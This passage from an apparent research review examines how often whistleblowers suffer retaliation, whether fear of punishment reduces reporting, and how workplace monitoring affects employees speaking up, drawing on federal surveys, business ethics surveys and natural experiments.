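The fourth is 8.1%, the share of all respondents who said they had experienced or observed retaliation for whistleblowing. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) shows this share rising to 14.3% in 2016 and falling to 6.5% in 2021. The question in the board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* (2021) was whether an official in the respondent's work unit had taken or threatened action against an employee for reporting wrongdoing in the past two years. Ten colleagues could all answer yes because of one case, and most people who answered no probably worked in units where nobody had reported anything.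 The fall after 2016 might therefore reflect less retaliation or fewer reports to retaliate against.

The Board warned in its newsletter about the perception data: "we cannot use it to state what actually happened" (quoted in Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021*, 2023).

### What the punishment consists of

Dismissal is rare in these surveys. The table shows what the roughly 400 people in the 2010 survey said they had experienced. They could choose more than one answer.

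| Form of reprisal | Share who experienced it |
|---|---|
| Shunning by coworkers or managers | 64% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 54% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 50% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 46% |
| Denial of promotion | 39% |
| Demotion | 15% |
| Suspension | 15% |
| Dismissal | 9% |

Shunning, the most common form of retaliation, isn't illegal, because federal law covers only personnel actions such as appraisals, transfers and promotions. The Merit Systems Protection Board thought that some of the retaliation employees described might therefore fall outside the legal definition, and that some of their reports of wrongdoing might not count as protected disclosures. It also suggested that managers sometimes explain their decisions badly, so employees assume the decisions were retaliation, and that agencies really were retaliating in other cases.

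The 1993 report argued that retaliation had become subtler. Compared with 1983, fewer of the people who suffered reprisals described demotions, suspensions or transfers, while the share who described poor appraisals rose from 21% to 47%. The argument could well be right, since a manager can write a harsh appraisal without the approvals that a demotion requires. But the 1983 figures are weak evidence because they come from very few people. The Merit Systems Protection Board had also reported in 1984, using the answers of just 55 people, that only 4% of the victims in 14 agencies had actually received a poor appraisal.

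In 1992, 43% of those who suffered reprisal or were threatened with it did nothing about it, and fewer than one in ten of those who acted said that their situation improved. For its 2011 report, the Board asked agencies' inspectors general, whose offices receive many of these disclosures, what they would privately advise someone they cared about. Many said they would encourage the person to come forward, but most added a warning about the possible consequences.

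### Who is most at risk

Rehg and colleagues (2008), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, studied military and civilian employees of a large US base. Women were more likely than men to say they had suffered retaliation. The risk was higher for both when other people did not support them, and for men it was also higher when they had little power. Power did not significantly predict retaliation against women, but the seriousness of the wrongdoing and whether it had directly affected them did.

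Rank may protect men who report wrongdoing but do little to protect women. Alternatively, the women may more often have been reporting something done to them by a particular person, who then had both a motive and an opportunity to retaliate. The study measured perceived retaliation, so it could not rule out that women and men describe similar treatment differently.

An older study suggests the opposite relationship between power and retaliation. Parmerlee, Near and Jensen (1982) surveyed people who had filed complaints of unfair employment discrimination. Organizations were more likely to retaliate against those whose cases lacked public support, and against those they valued for their age, experience or education. The latter finding is hard to reconcile with Near and Miceli's later prediction that an organization would hesitate to punish someone it could not easily replace. Perhaps a respected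 employee's complaint is more believable, and therefore more threatening. She may also have more to lose, such as a promotion that a junior colleague would not have received anyway.

In both studies, however, isolated complainants fared worse. The risk to the engineer with the faulty test would therefore depend partly on whether her teammates are willing to say they saw the missing answers too.

A person's job also seems to affect their risk of retaliation. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a short news item, describes a survey co-authored by Miceli of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. Only about 8% said they had experienced retaliation. Auditors are paid to find misconduct, so colleagues may see their reports as routine. Auditors who complained anonymously but were later identified may have fared worse than those who complained openly, though only about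 39 auditors reported retaliation, too few to support much comparison among them.

Researchers can't easily tell whether reporting outside the organization raises the risk of retaliation, because people often go outside after they have already been punished. In the military base study, women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to blow the whistle again through external channels. A survey could therefore find a high rate of retaliation among external reporters even if much of it happened before they went outside. Researchers would need the dates of each report and each reprisal to tell which came first.

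Retaliation may also involve more than one person. In the Board's 2021 survey, respondents who had perceived retaliation against a whistleblower could identify who was responsible from a list that included coworkers, team leaders, supervisors, managers, executives and human resources staff. About 31% named at least three of these groups. An employee in trouble with her supervisor therefore can't always count on a fair hearing from the supervisor's own manager.

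### The Global Business Ethics Survey

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an association for people who run corporate ethics programs, publishes a much higher figure for businesses. For *The Global Business Ethics Survey*, it surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries online between August 2022 and January 2023. All were adults who worked at least 20 hours a week for a single employer. The Initiative reports medians across countries, so Lebanon, with 532 respondents, counts as much as the United States, with 4,938.

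In the median country, 65% of employees had seen at least one of 26 kinds of misconduct in the past year. Of those, 72% had reported it, and 46% of the people who reported said they had suffered retaliation.

The 46% combines people who suffered retaliation after some of their reports with people who suffered it after every one. Someone who made five reports and suffered retaliation after only one is included, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of making a single report. If each report carried an independent 10% chance of retaliation, someone who made five would have a 41% chance of suffering it at least once (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41).

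Multiplying the survey's three medians gives a rough estimate that about 21% of all employees had suffered retaliation for reporting something, compared with 1% in the Board's 2010 survey. American civil servants may be better protected than the average employee elsewhere, but that hardly seems enough to explain a twentyfold difference. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The Board asked whether people had seen illegal or wasteful activity, and 11% had. The Initiative listed many specific kinds of misconduct, which is likely to remind people of incidents that a general question would miss, including many minor ones.

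The Initiative calls the 46% an "all-time high", unchanged since its 2020 edition, but that record covers only two editions. The Initiative changed its questions about retaliation for the 2020 edition and says that global trends from before then are not available. The two editions aren't strictly comparable either, because the earlier figures focused on 10 countries instead of 42.

In a later analysis of the same data, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024) compares workplaces by how much managers discouraged people from speaking up. Among employees who reported wrongdoing, 59% said they had suffered retaliation in workplaces where managers strongly discouraged speaking up, compared with 22% where managers did little to discourage it. Part of this gap comes from how discouragement was measured, because one sign of it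 was that supervisors tolerated retaliation, and employees who had suffered retaliation were presumably more likely to say that their supervisors tolerated it.

### How many people report, and why the others don't

Rates of reporting vary almost as much as rates of retaliation. Among federal employees who saw wrongdoing, 30% reported it in 1980 and 50% in 1992, while the Initiative's median is 72%. All of these figures rely on people's recollections. In *A Word to the Wise*, Miceli, Near and Dworkin mention a 2007 Australian survey that found rates of wrongdoing and whistleblowing close to those in the Board's surveys, and suggest that similar laws may be part of the reason.

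Whether people reported wrongdoing also depended on what kind it was. In the Board's 1992 survey, 78% of people who had seen someone tolerate a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35% of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit. The 78% figure is probably based on only a little over 100 people, but the difference fits the idea that employees feel a stronger duty to report a hazard than an abuse of privilege.

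The Board also asked people who had kept quiet why they did so, and let them give more than one reason. In every survey, more of them said that speaking up would be futile than said that they were afraid.

| Reason for not reporting | 1980 | 1983 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would be done | 53% | 53% | 59% |
| Fear of reprisal | 19% | 37% | 33% |

The 1983 figures come from GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, which took them from the Board's report. Between 1980 and 1983, the share who mentioned fear nearly doubled, while the rate of reprisal among people identified as having reported wrongdoing rose by only a few percentage points. Fear may therefore depend on many things besides the actual risk, such as how often people hear about bad cases. In 1992, 20% of those who kept quiet also said they were afraid someone would disclose their identity.

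Fear looks more common in businesses, though the question was different. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 62% of employees saw at least one risk of personal harm when considering whether to report misconduct, and 24% did not trust that their report would stay confidential. Its list of harms included being labeled a snitch, which was not among the reasons on the Board's 1992 list. Attitudes also differ between countries, although telling a pollster you would report wrongdoing is easier than doing it. Miceli and colleagues cite a 2007 Ernst and Young survey of people who worked for multinational companies in Europe. In the United Kingdom, 86% said they would feel comfortable blowing the whistle, but fewer than half did in France, Austria and the Czech Republic.

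### Well-known whistleblowers

Studies of known whistleblowers report worse outcomes than surveys of ordinary employees. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, and almost three quarters were American. Beri and Baker reconstructed the events from interviews, news reports and academic work.

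Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the study had suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because 17 had clearly suffered it and the evidence on three more was unclear. Between 20% and 30% had unjustly lost their jobs, and four people, or 13%, had received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half, but it helped at least 17%. Erin Brockovich, for example, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a well-known environmental campaigner.

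With only 30 cases, chance alone could shift these percentages by 15 points or more. A more serious problem is that the lists are of famous people, and retaliation helps make people famous. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers punish 200 of them. If 5% of the punished employees become well known but only 1% of the others do, there will be 18 famous whistleblowers, 10 of whom were punished. A researcher who studied those 18 would find a retaliation rate of 56%, though the true rate was 20%.

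Fame probably distorts the sample in other ways too. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers had sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to anonymous sources making less appealing news stories. Their sample also left out whistleblowers whose reports had no effect. Half of the 30 first complained to someone outside the organization, and at least 83% eventually did so. These cases may be a reasonable comparison for an engineer who takes her evidence to a regulator and then to a newspaper, but they provide little evidence about what happens to an engineer who calls the company's hotline.

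### Why the surveys can be wrong in both directions

Surveys of current staff miss many of the people who suffered most. People who lost their jobs for reporting wrongdoing would not normally receive the Board's questionnaire, and the Board called it odd that 9% of reprisal victims in 2010 said their agency had fired them. Those employees must have won their jobs back or found new ones in government. Suppose that an agency still employs 100 people who were identified as having reported wrongdoing, and 36 of them say they have suffered reprisal or a threat. If 10 others have resigned or lost their jobs over their reports, the true figure is 46 out of 110, or 42% rather than 36%.

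Retaliation rates also leave out people who never reported. If employees can tell which bosses are vindictive, those who work for such bosses will keep quiet, and the reporters will mostly be people with reason to expect decent treatment. The rate among reporters would then understate the risk of reporting for those who kept quiet, and an office where everyone was too afraid to report would have no retaliation to count.

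Surveys may also miss some retaliation because of when it happens. Earlier research by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that retaliation usually begins within three weeks of a report but can continue for a year or longer. A survey that asks about the past 12 months may capture a manager's first angry reaction but miss that the employee was passed over for promotion two years later.

Other errors make retaliation look more common than it is. In the 2010 survey, about 18% of identified reporters said they had received a poor appraisal as a reprisal, but some might have received one anyway. A researcher could estimate how many by looking at similar employees who had reported nothing. If 8% of those employees also had poor appraisals, reporting would account for only about 10 of the 18 percentage points.

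These errors do not fully cancel out, and nobody knows exactly how large they are. The federal surveys suggest that between one in five and just over one in three people who report wrongdoing under their own names in ordinary organizations will later say management punished or threatened them. The risk of losing their jobs is much lower, though these surveys measure it poorly. The table compares the main estimates.

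| Source | People counted | What counted as retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | All federal employees | Reprisal or a threat against the respondent | about 1% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2021 | All federal employees | Retaliation that the respondent experienced or observed | 6.5% |
| *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* | Internal auditors who reported misconduct | Retaliation, as the auditor described it | about 8% |
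| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 | Identified reporters in 15 agencies | Reprisal or a threat | 20% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Identified reporters | Actual reprisal, chosen from a list | 22% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Identified reporters | Reprisal or a threat by management | 36% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2022–2023 | Employees in 42 countries who reported misconduct | Any retaliation after some or all of their reports | 46% |
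| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers | Retaliation in published accounts | 57–67% |

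## Whether the threat of punishment reduces reporting

Employees who keep quiet about wrongdoing often say they were afraid, but early researchers found little evidence that this fear affected what people did. In the two 1983 studies that Near and Miceli cite, retaliation for one complaint made little difference to people's willingness to complain again. Among US federal employees, both reporting and reprisals against those identified as having reported became more common between 1983 and 1992. Neither result is what one would expect if the threat of punishment keeps many people quiet.

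### What people say they would do and what they did

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. In some samples, researchers measured whether people said they would report wrongdoing, and in others, whether they had reported it. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to intentions to report than to actual reporting.

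Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) note in *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally* that people with supportive supervisors were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing (a correlation of 0.28) but slightly less likely to have done so (−0.12). Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran suggested that employees may want to protect a boss who has treated them well. Reporting may also have damaged the relationship, since employees whose boss turned against them after a report are unlikely to describe that boss as supportive.

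Some of the gap between intentions and behavior may come from how researchers measure them. They usually rate intentions on a five- or seven-point scale but record actual reporting as yes or no, and a yes-or-no measure tends to produce smaller correlations. Real cases also differ in ways that a questionnaire leaves out, such as whether the employee had proof or whether a colleague had already reported the problem.

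The seriousness of the wrongdoing can also hide the effect of a threat, because people are more likely to report serious wrongdoing and those responsible for it have more reason to threaten potential whistleblowers. In the invented example below, a threat lowers reporting by ten percentage points whether the wrongdoing is minor or serious.

| | Reported, of those threatened | Reported, of those not threatened |
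|---|---|---|
| Minor wrongdoing | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Serious wrongdoing | 42 of 60 (70%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| All wrongdoing | 46 of 80 (58%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

A researcher looking only at the bottom row would conclude that threats make people more likely to report. Asking people how serious the wrongdoing was only partly corrects for this, because those who kept quiet have a reason to remember it as minor.

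The most frightened employees may also be missing from the data. Researchers who study actual reporting usually ask first whether respondents have seen any wrongdoing, and drop everyone who says no. An engineer who fears what she might find in a log can avoid opening it, then truthfully say she saw nothing. Others may have quit, or may not trust the survey enough to answer it.

*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) avoided some of these problems by measuring both intentions and behavior in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime, such as fraud, at their current company. Oelrich asked these people what they had done about it and asked the rest what they would do if they suspected one. About 43% of those who had suspected a crime had reported it.

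In this survey, fear mattered more in real decisions than in imagined ones, the reverse of the 2005 pattern. On a scale from one to five, each additional point of fear went with 0.32 points less reporting among people who had faced a real decision, but only 0.08 points less willingness to report among those imagining one. This difference is probably exaggerated, because Oelrich scored real decisions as either one or five, which made them vary more than the imagined ones. When Oelrich used a different model and kept only the most definite hypothetical answers, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.40 and 0.35. The survey suggests that fear matters at least as much in real decisions as in imagined ones.

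However, only one of the three questions Oelrich used to measure fear of retaliation was about negative consequences at work. Another was about whether people feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, which is a worry about futility. The third was about whether they doubted that the company would keep their identity confidential.

Employees at companies with a code of conduct, ethics training or a compliance officer were more likely to have reported what they suspected, but they were no less afraid. These measures may work mainly by making it clear what to report and to whom. Rank made no detectable difference to reporting, which counts against the idea that senior employees speak up more because they have more power.

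### Fear and ethical bosses

Mayer and colleagues tested whether fear helps explain why employees with ethical bosses are more likely to report misconduct. They surveyed 33,756 employees of 16 manufacturing and technology companies, of whom 6,554 had seen someone break their company's ethical standards in the past year. Of those, 51% said they had told management or another appropriate person. The survey relied on employees' memories of reporting inside their company, which is closer to the engineer's choice about her faulty test than complaining to a regulator would be.

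The survey measured fear by asking employees whether management would see them as troublemakers for reporting a concern, and whether coworkers would see them as snitches. The odds that someone had reported the misconduct were about 25% lower for each additional point of fear on the five-point scale. For example, an employee with a 50% chance of reporting would have a 43% chance if she were one point more afraid.

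Employees who rated their boss as more ethical were less afraid of retaliation and more likely to have reported the misconduct. When Mayer and colleagues took fear into account, the coefficient relating ethical leadership to reporting fell from 0.28 to 0.20. Fear may therefore explain some of a boss's influence, though probably not most of it. Having an ethical boss made little difference where coworkers behaved badly, perhaps because a boss can't stop colleagues from shunning someone they regard as a snitch.

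All the employees described their fear after they had decided whether to report. Someone whose report went well would have less reason to be afraid by the time of the survey, and someone who kept quiet might exaggerate the danger to justify their silence. The 25% figure could therefore overstate how much fear influenced the decision. The questions also covered only reputation, so they are a poor guide to how people respond to the risk of losing their jobs.

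To test cause and effect more directly, the researchers ran an experiment with 116 people. They told each participant to work on a business problem with five online teammates, without using the internet, for a team prize of $300. The experimenter controlled all five teammates' accounts. About halfway through, one teammate told the group they had looked up the method on a phone. Three others then either objected or congratulated the cheater, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether any issues had come up, and 47% of participants mentioned the cheating.

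Participants whose teammates had approved of the cheating were clearly more afraid of retaliation or of looking like a snitch, but they were hardly less likely to mention the cheating. The correlation between fear and reporting was only −0.06, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for several other factors. Reporting increased when the team leader had stressed fair play and the teammates had also objected to the cheating.

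Mayer and colleagues take the results as support for their theory that leadership affects reporting through fear. The experiment is fairly weak support, because it changed how afraid people were but had little effect on what they did on average. It is also weak evidence against the theory, because the participants would probably never deal with these teammates again, and some may have forgotten to mention the cheating when asked such a general question. Believing that a report would be futile did not predict reporting either, although employees in surveys often give this as their reason for silence.

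### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Better evidence comes from events that change how much people stand to lose by reporting, for reasons unrelated to the wrongdoing they have seen. In the simple rule p × B > q × L, such an event changes L, the loss from punishment. Suppose the engineer's expected benefit from speaking up is 30, and she sees a 10% chance of a punishment that would mean a loss of 400. Her expected loss is 40, so she stays silent. If more generous unemployment benefits reduced the loss from punishment to 280, her expected loss would fall to 28 and she would speak up, even though her employer was just as likely to punish her.

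Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, tested this prediction using large increases in US unemployment benefits. They counted the complaints employees at each workplace filed with the safety regulator. Complaints, violations and penalties all rose after benefits increased. The effects were concentrated in companies where the researchers considered retaliation more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls.

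This is probably the most direct evidence that the threat of losing a job suppresses actual reports. The complaints record what people did, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's memory or description of their own fear. The increase in violations also suggests that at least some of the additional complaints were about real hazards, because baseless complaints alone should not have led inspectors to find more to penalize.

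The study assumes that nothing else affecting complaints changed along with the benefits. Higher benefits may also make employees less anxious to please their bosses. Dahl and Knepper cite a study that found supermarket cashiers became less productive when benefits expanded. Some of the increase in complaints could therefore come from workers who cared less about keeping their jobs, rather than from workers who had long wanted to report a hazard but were afraid. In either case, employees complained more when losing a job would cost them less.

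### Harassment charges in North Carolina

In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied formal charges that US workers filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against workplace discrimination. In anonymous surveys, at least one worker in 28 reports having been sexually harassed in the past year, but only about one in 11,000 files a charge.

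Since nobody knows how much harassment goes unreported in each state, Dahl and Knepper looked at how strong the charges were. They reasoned that when reporting is more dangerous, people will endure more before they file. Suppose ten people suffer harassment with severities from one to ten, and the commission upholds charges of severity eight or more. If everyone at five or above files, the commission upholds three of six charges. If people wait until the severity reaches seven, it upholds three of four, a higher share because fewer people with weaker cases filed.

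In July 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 a week for 26 weeks to $350 a week for 20 weeks. This halved the most that a worker who lost her job could collect, to about $7,000. The state made the cut because its unemployment fund was running out of money, a reason unrelated to harassment.

Before North Carolina cut its benefits, about 21% of the state's sexual harassment charges had merit, meaning that the employer settled, the worker withdrew the charge after receiving something in return, or the commission found reasonable cause. Dahl and Knepper compared North Carolina with other Southern states that had not changed their benefits and found that the cut raised this share by about seven percentage points. The appendix to their revised paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026, puts the increase at 6.7 points, or nearly a third.

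The number of charges did not measurably fall. The appendix estimates a drop of about 2%, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16% to a rise of about 13%. If the total stayed the same while a larger share had merit, the number of well-founded charges must have risen, which at first sight suggests that employees were speaking up more.

Dahl and Knepper argue that employers behaved worse once they realized that workers had become more reluctant to complain. On this account, some victims kept quiet about harassment they would previously have reported, while others filed charges over new or more severe harassment. In the 2022 version, they estimated that the benefit cut had prevented about 307 charges, compared with the 778 that workers filed. The 307 figure depends on their model rather than a direct count. In the appendix, they acknowledge that they can't tell how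 much of the increase in merit came from workers' greater reluctance to report and how much from employers' worse behavior.

Another reason for caution is that only North Carolina made such a deep cut, so something else that happened there in 2013 could have contributed. Six other states shortened their benefits without lowering the weekly amount. In the 2022 version, charges in Georgia followed a pattern similar to North Carolina's, but the other five showed no consistent change.

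Dahl and Knepper also looked at unemployment, which makes it harder to find another job. An increase of one percentage point in local unemployment raised the share of charges with merit from 25.5% to just under 25.6%, a very small effect in the direction they predicted. During the recession that began in 2007, Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose much more than charges did. This may mean that more people suffered harassment without reporting it, but people also search for the phrase for other reasons, and the comparison covers the whole country.

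### Protection against dismissal and workplace injuries

Most US employers can dismiss a worker for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Beginning in California, state courts made an exception for workers who act in line with public policy, and by the early 1980s it had grown to cover whistleblowing and filing workplace injury claims. Courts in one state had adopted the exception by 1970, and courts in 42 had by 1990. The timing depended largely on when a suitable case happened to reach a judge, so it probably had little to do with how safe a state's workplaces were becoming.

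Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell by 11–13% in states that adopted the exception. They measured injuries mainly by counting inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers. Separate records of workplace deaths showed a decline of about the same size. Injuries had not been falling unusually fast in these states beforehand, and most of the improvement appeared by the year after adoption.

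The likely explanation is that employers fixed hazards because they expected workers to complain or claim compensation. Johnson and colleagues found some support for this in inspections that the regulator had scheduled for other reasons. In their fullest model, violations in these inspections outside construction were about 13% less serious after a state adopted the exception.

Laws passed by state legislatures had less effect on injuries than the court rulings did. Laws protecting whistleblowers may have reduced injuries, but the estimates varied with the method, and laws protecting injury claims had no detectable effect. Under the court-made exception, a dismissed worker could sue for punitive damages, which can greatly exceed lost wages. Most of the state laws did not allow this, and the ones that allowed it reduced injuries more. A rule may not deter a company much if the worst penalty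 is paying the wages it would have paid anyway.

Unions also seem to have mattered. Injuries fell by about 20% in unionized workplaces, while the decline elsewhere was smaller and could have been due to chance. Unions tell workers about their rights and help them file complaints, so non-union workers may not have known that the courts had made reporting safer.

This study counted injuries rather than reports, so it doesn't show that workers reported more hazards. Complaints might even have fallen if employers removed hazards before anyone needed to complain. The study also can't separate the effects of protecting whistleblowing from those of protecting injury claims, because the exception covered both. Making it safer to claim compensation could have improved safety even if nobody became more willing to report a hazard.

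### Immigration enforcement

In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson studied Secure Communities, a US program that made complaining more dangerous. Under the program, the government checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records. According to Dahl and Knepper's summary, the program made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions, and injury rates later rose.

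Complaints can fall because workplaces are safer or because workers are more frightened, and looking at injuries as well helps distinguish the two. If workplaces had become safer, injuries should have fallen too, but they rose. This suggests that workers were keeping quiet about hazards, and perhaps that employers were taking less care as a result.

It is less clear whom the workers feared. They may have feared retaliation, since an employer could punish a complaint by threatening to contact the immigration authorities. But immigrants might also have avoided a safety regulator because it was part of the government, even if their employer would have welcomed the complaint. The two fears would have the same effect on the number of complaints, but protecting workers from dismissal would do little to reduce fear of the government.

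### What these studies did not change

The four natural experiments differ in what they varied and what they measured. The table also includes Mayer and colleagues' two studies of actual reporting.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Who received the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues, survey | Employees' fear | Recalled reports | Someone inside the company |
| Mayer and colleagues, experiment | Leader's message and teammates' reactions | Observed reports | The experimenter |
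| Heese and Pérez-Cavazos | Unemployment benefits | Recorded safety complaints | Regulator |
| Dahl and Knepper | Unemployment benefits and local unemployment | Strength and number of harassment charges | Regulator |
| Johnson and colleagues | Legal protection against dismissal | Injuries | No reports counted |
| *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* | Immigration enforcement | Complaints and injuries | Regulator |

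The natural experiments that counted reports measured only complaints to regulators, so they don't directly show how many people would tell a manager about a hazard. An employee deciding whether to mention a fault in a meeting is unlikely to be thinking about unemployment benefits. She may be more worried about annoying the person who runs the meeting, and no court ruling will protect her from that. The threat of job loss could therefore affect internal reports less than it affects complaints to regulators. It could also affect them more, if people who fear for their jobs avoid even the first conversation with a manager.

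None of these studies changed how closely an employer watched its staff. Higher benefits reduce what a worker loses when she is fired, and legal protection makes her employer less likely to fire her. Monitoring might make it easier for the employer to find out who complained. According to the simple rule, this should also discourage reporting, because doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the loss. But the rule is only a rough description of how people decide, and these studies did not test whether people respond to a higher chance of punishment in the same way as to a larger loss.

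The harassment charges are an especially poor guide to how monitoring affects reporting. The commission notifies the employer within ten days of receiving a charge, and the process makes it difficult for the worker to remain anonymous. A worker who files must already assume that her employer will find out, so the employer would learn little about who had complained by reading her email. Monitoring could matter much more to someone who hopes to raise a concern anonymously.

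### When punishment leads to outside reports

Retaliation doesn't always silence people. Some employees who face retaliation for complaining internally then go to a regulator or a journalist, as the corporate whistleblowers in Near and Miceli's case studies did. If this happens often, punishing internal complaints may increase reports to outsiders.

The simple rule helps to explain why. Once an employer has fired an employee, she no longer has that job to lose, and the employer can do much less to punish her for contacting a regulator, so q × L falls. She may also have more to gain, because an outside report might now bring compensation or clear her name.

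Harassment charges fit this account. Between 2000 and 2015, about 64% of sexual harassment charges also alleged retaliation, compared with 31% of other discrimination charges. Most people who alleged retaliation said their employer had fired them. To have faced retaliation, they must usually have complained to someone at work before they went to the commission.

According to the appendix to Dahl and Knepper's published article, when local unemployment rose by one percentage point, the number of sexual harassment charges that did not allege retaliation fell by about 5%, while the number that did hardly changed. One would expect this if a weak job market frightens people who still have something to lose but has less effect on those whose employers have already punished them. However, employers may also retaliate more during a recession, when they can easily replace workers, and the additional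 victims could hide a decline in how often people who suffer retaliation file charges.

Money is unlikely to be the main reason punished workers file. The average payout from the commission's process was about $6,000 whether or not the worker alleged retaliation. Some may want their jobs back or public recognition that the employer was wrong, and others may be angry.

The threat of retaliation can silence many employees, while actual retaliation can drive a few to report outside the organization. Suppose that 100 employees each notice a fault. Under a fair manager, 70 tell the manager, and two of them, unhappy with the response, later go to a regulator. Under a vindictive manager, only 40 say anything. The manager punishes ten of them, and six of those ten go to the regulator. The regulator receives three times as many reports under the vindictive manager, although 30 fewer employees have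 spoken up.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the balance between the two effects across a large group of organizations. But they illustrate why a complaint to a regulator doesn't prove that a company's employees feel free to speak.

Punishment is also not enough to make most employees report outside the company. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know that a regulator has a whistleblowing program, or doubt that it would investigate their tip. An employee whose manager has punished her may therefore give up and look for another job without telling a regulator what she knows.

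## What workplace monitoring does to speaking up

Very few researchers have studied whether monitoring makes employees less willing to speak up. Their results suggest that it can, but come from small surveys and interviews about suggestions and working conditions. None of the researchers counted reports of hazards or wrongdoing before and after an employer began monitoring staff. The evidence that monitoring silences people is therefore mostly indirect, such as whether it makes them more stressed or less trusting.

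### Employees in publishing and travel

The most direct survey is Kensbock and Stöckmann's *Big brother is watching you* (2021). They chose German publishers and travel companies because digital technology had disrupted both industries. They phoned companies picked at random from a database, then emailed a questionnaire to 721 people who had expressed interest. Of these, 181 completed it, and 100 employees remained after the researchers excluded executives, who are more likely to order surveillance than to experience it.

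The researchers measured surveillance with a single item, which asked employees how much they agreed, from one (fully disagree) to seven (fully agree), that they felt "constantly being watched" through technology at work. To measure voice, they asked how often employees told managers their opinions about the company, their team and their own job, from one (never) to five (always). They also asked how much digital technology had changed the company and how keen employees were to learn new skills.

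Kensbock and Stöckmann expected that digital change would make people want to learn, and that learning would give them ideas worth raising. They thought feeling watched would interfere with the desire to learn, because people who feel controlled tend to lose interest in work they would otherwise do willingly. The table shows their main estimates.

| Relationship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Effect of one more point of digital change on interest in learning | 0.17 |
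| Effect of one more point of interest in learning on voice | 0.30 |
| Change in the effect of digital change on learning, for each extra point of felt surveillance | −0.15 |

For an employee who feels as watched as the average respondent, the link between digital change and voice that runs through learning is about 0.05 (0.17 × 0.30). One more point of felt surveillance would reduce that link by about 0.05 (0.15 × 0.30), roughly enough to cancel it. Among employees who felt less watched than most, an extra point of digital change went with 0.11 points more voice. Among those who felt more watched than most, it went with 0.02 points less voice, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

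The model allowed surveillance to affect voice only through learning, so its result doesn't show that watched employees speak up less. It didn't account for the person who matters most for safety, an engineer who is eager to learn but afraid that her manager will read her messages.

The measure of voice was also very different from a measure of safety reporting. Someone who gives her manager an opinion about the website every week would score highly even if she was hiding a serious fault. Sherf and colleagues found that feeling safe was more closely related to how much people withhold than to how much they say, so a study of silence might have found a larger or different effect of surveillance.

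Everyone answered all the questions at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused what. Employees whose managers listen to them may come to feel less watched, and a bad relationship with a manager could make someone feel watched, bored and reluctant to talk. With only 100 people, the estimates are also imprecise. The result is a reasonable hint that surveillance can discourage constructive suggestions, but it provides very little evidence about whether surveillance discourages warnings.

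### Later research on voice

More recent research has mostly concerned workers managed by software. A survey of 351 employees at a large Chinese platform company, each matched with a supervisor, covered several uses of such software separately. Employees who received feedback from the software felt more responsible for improving how the company worked, and this feeling was associated with speaking up more. Monitoring by the software had the opposite association, as did using it to give orders and set schedules. Feedback also requires the company to collect data about employees, so how it uses the data may matter as much as collecting it.

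*Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, a qualitative study of food-delivery workers, found that they had trouble expressing concerns and contesting decisions, and describes how control by an app can produce "enforced silence". But a courier who deals mainly with an app may have nobody to complain to, whether or not the app records anything. An engineer at an AI company usually has a manager nearby, so if she stays silent, it would be for another reason.

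For *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed nearly 400 industrial workers at 29 German organizations. Workers listed which of 15 monitoring techniques their company used and rated how much their supervisor encouraged them to express ideas and opinions. Within the same organization, workers who reported more monitoring tended to report slightly less encouragement, but the correlation (−0.13) could have been due to chance.

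### How monitoring could lead to silence

Employees may take monitoring as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, and trust the employer less in return. *Be Careful How You Do It* studied 354 Chinese employees and distinguished observational monitoring, in which managers watch from a distance, from interactional monitoring, in which they keep track of work by talking with the people doing it. Observational monitoring was associated with lower trust and interactional monitoring with higher trust. Psychological safety accounted for both links, which suggests that being watched makes people feel less safe and so trust the organization less.

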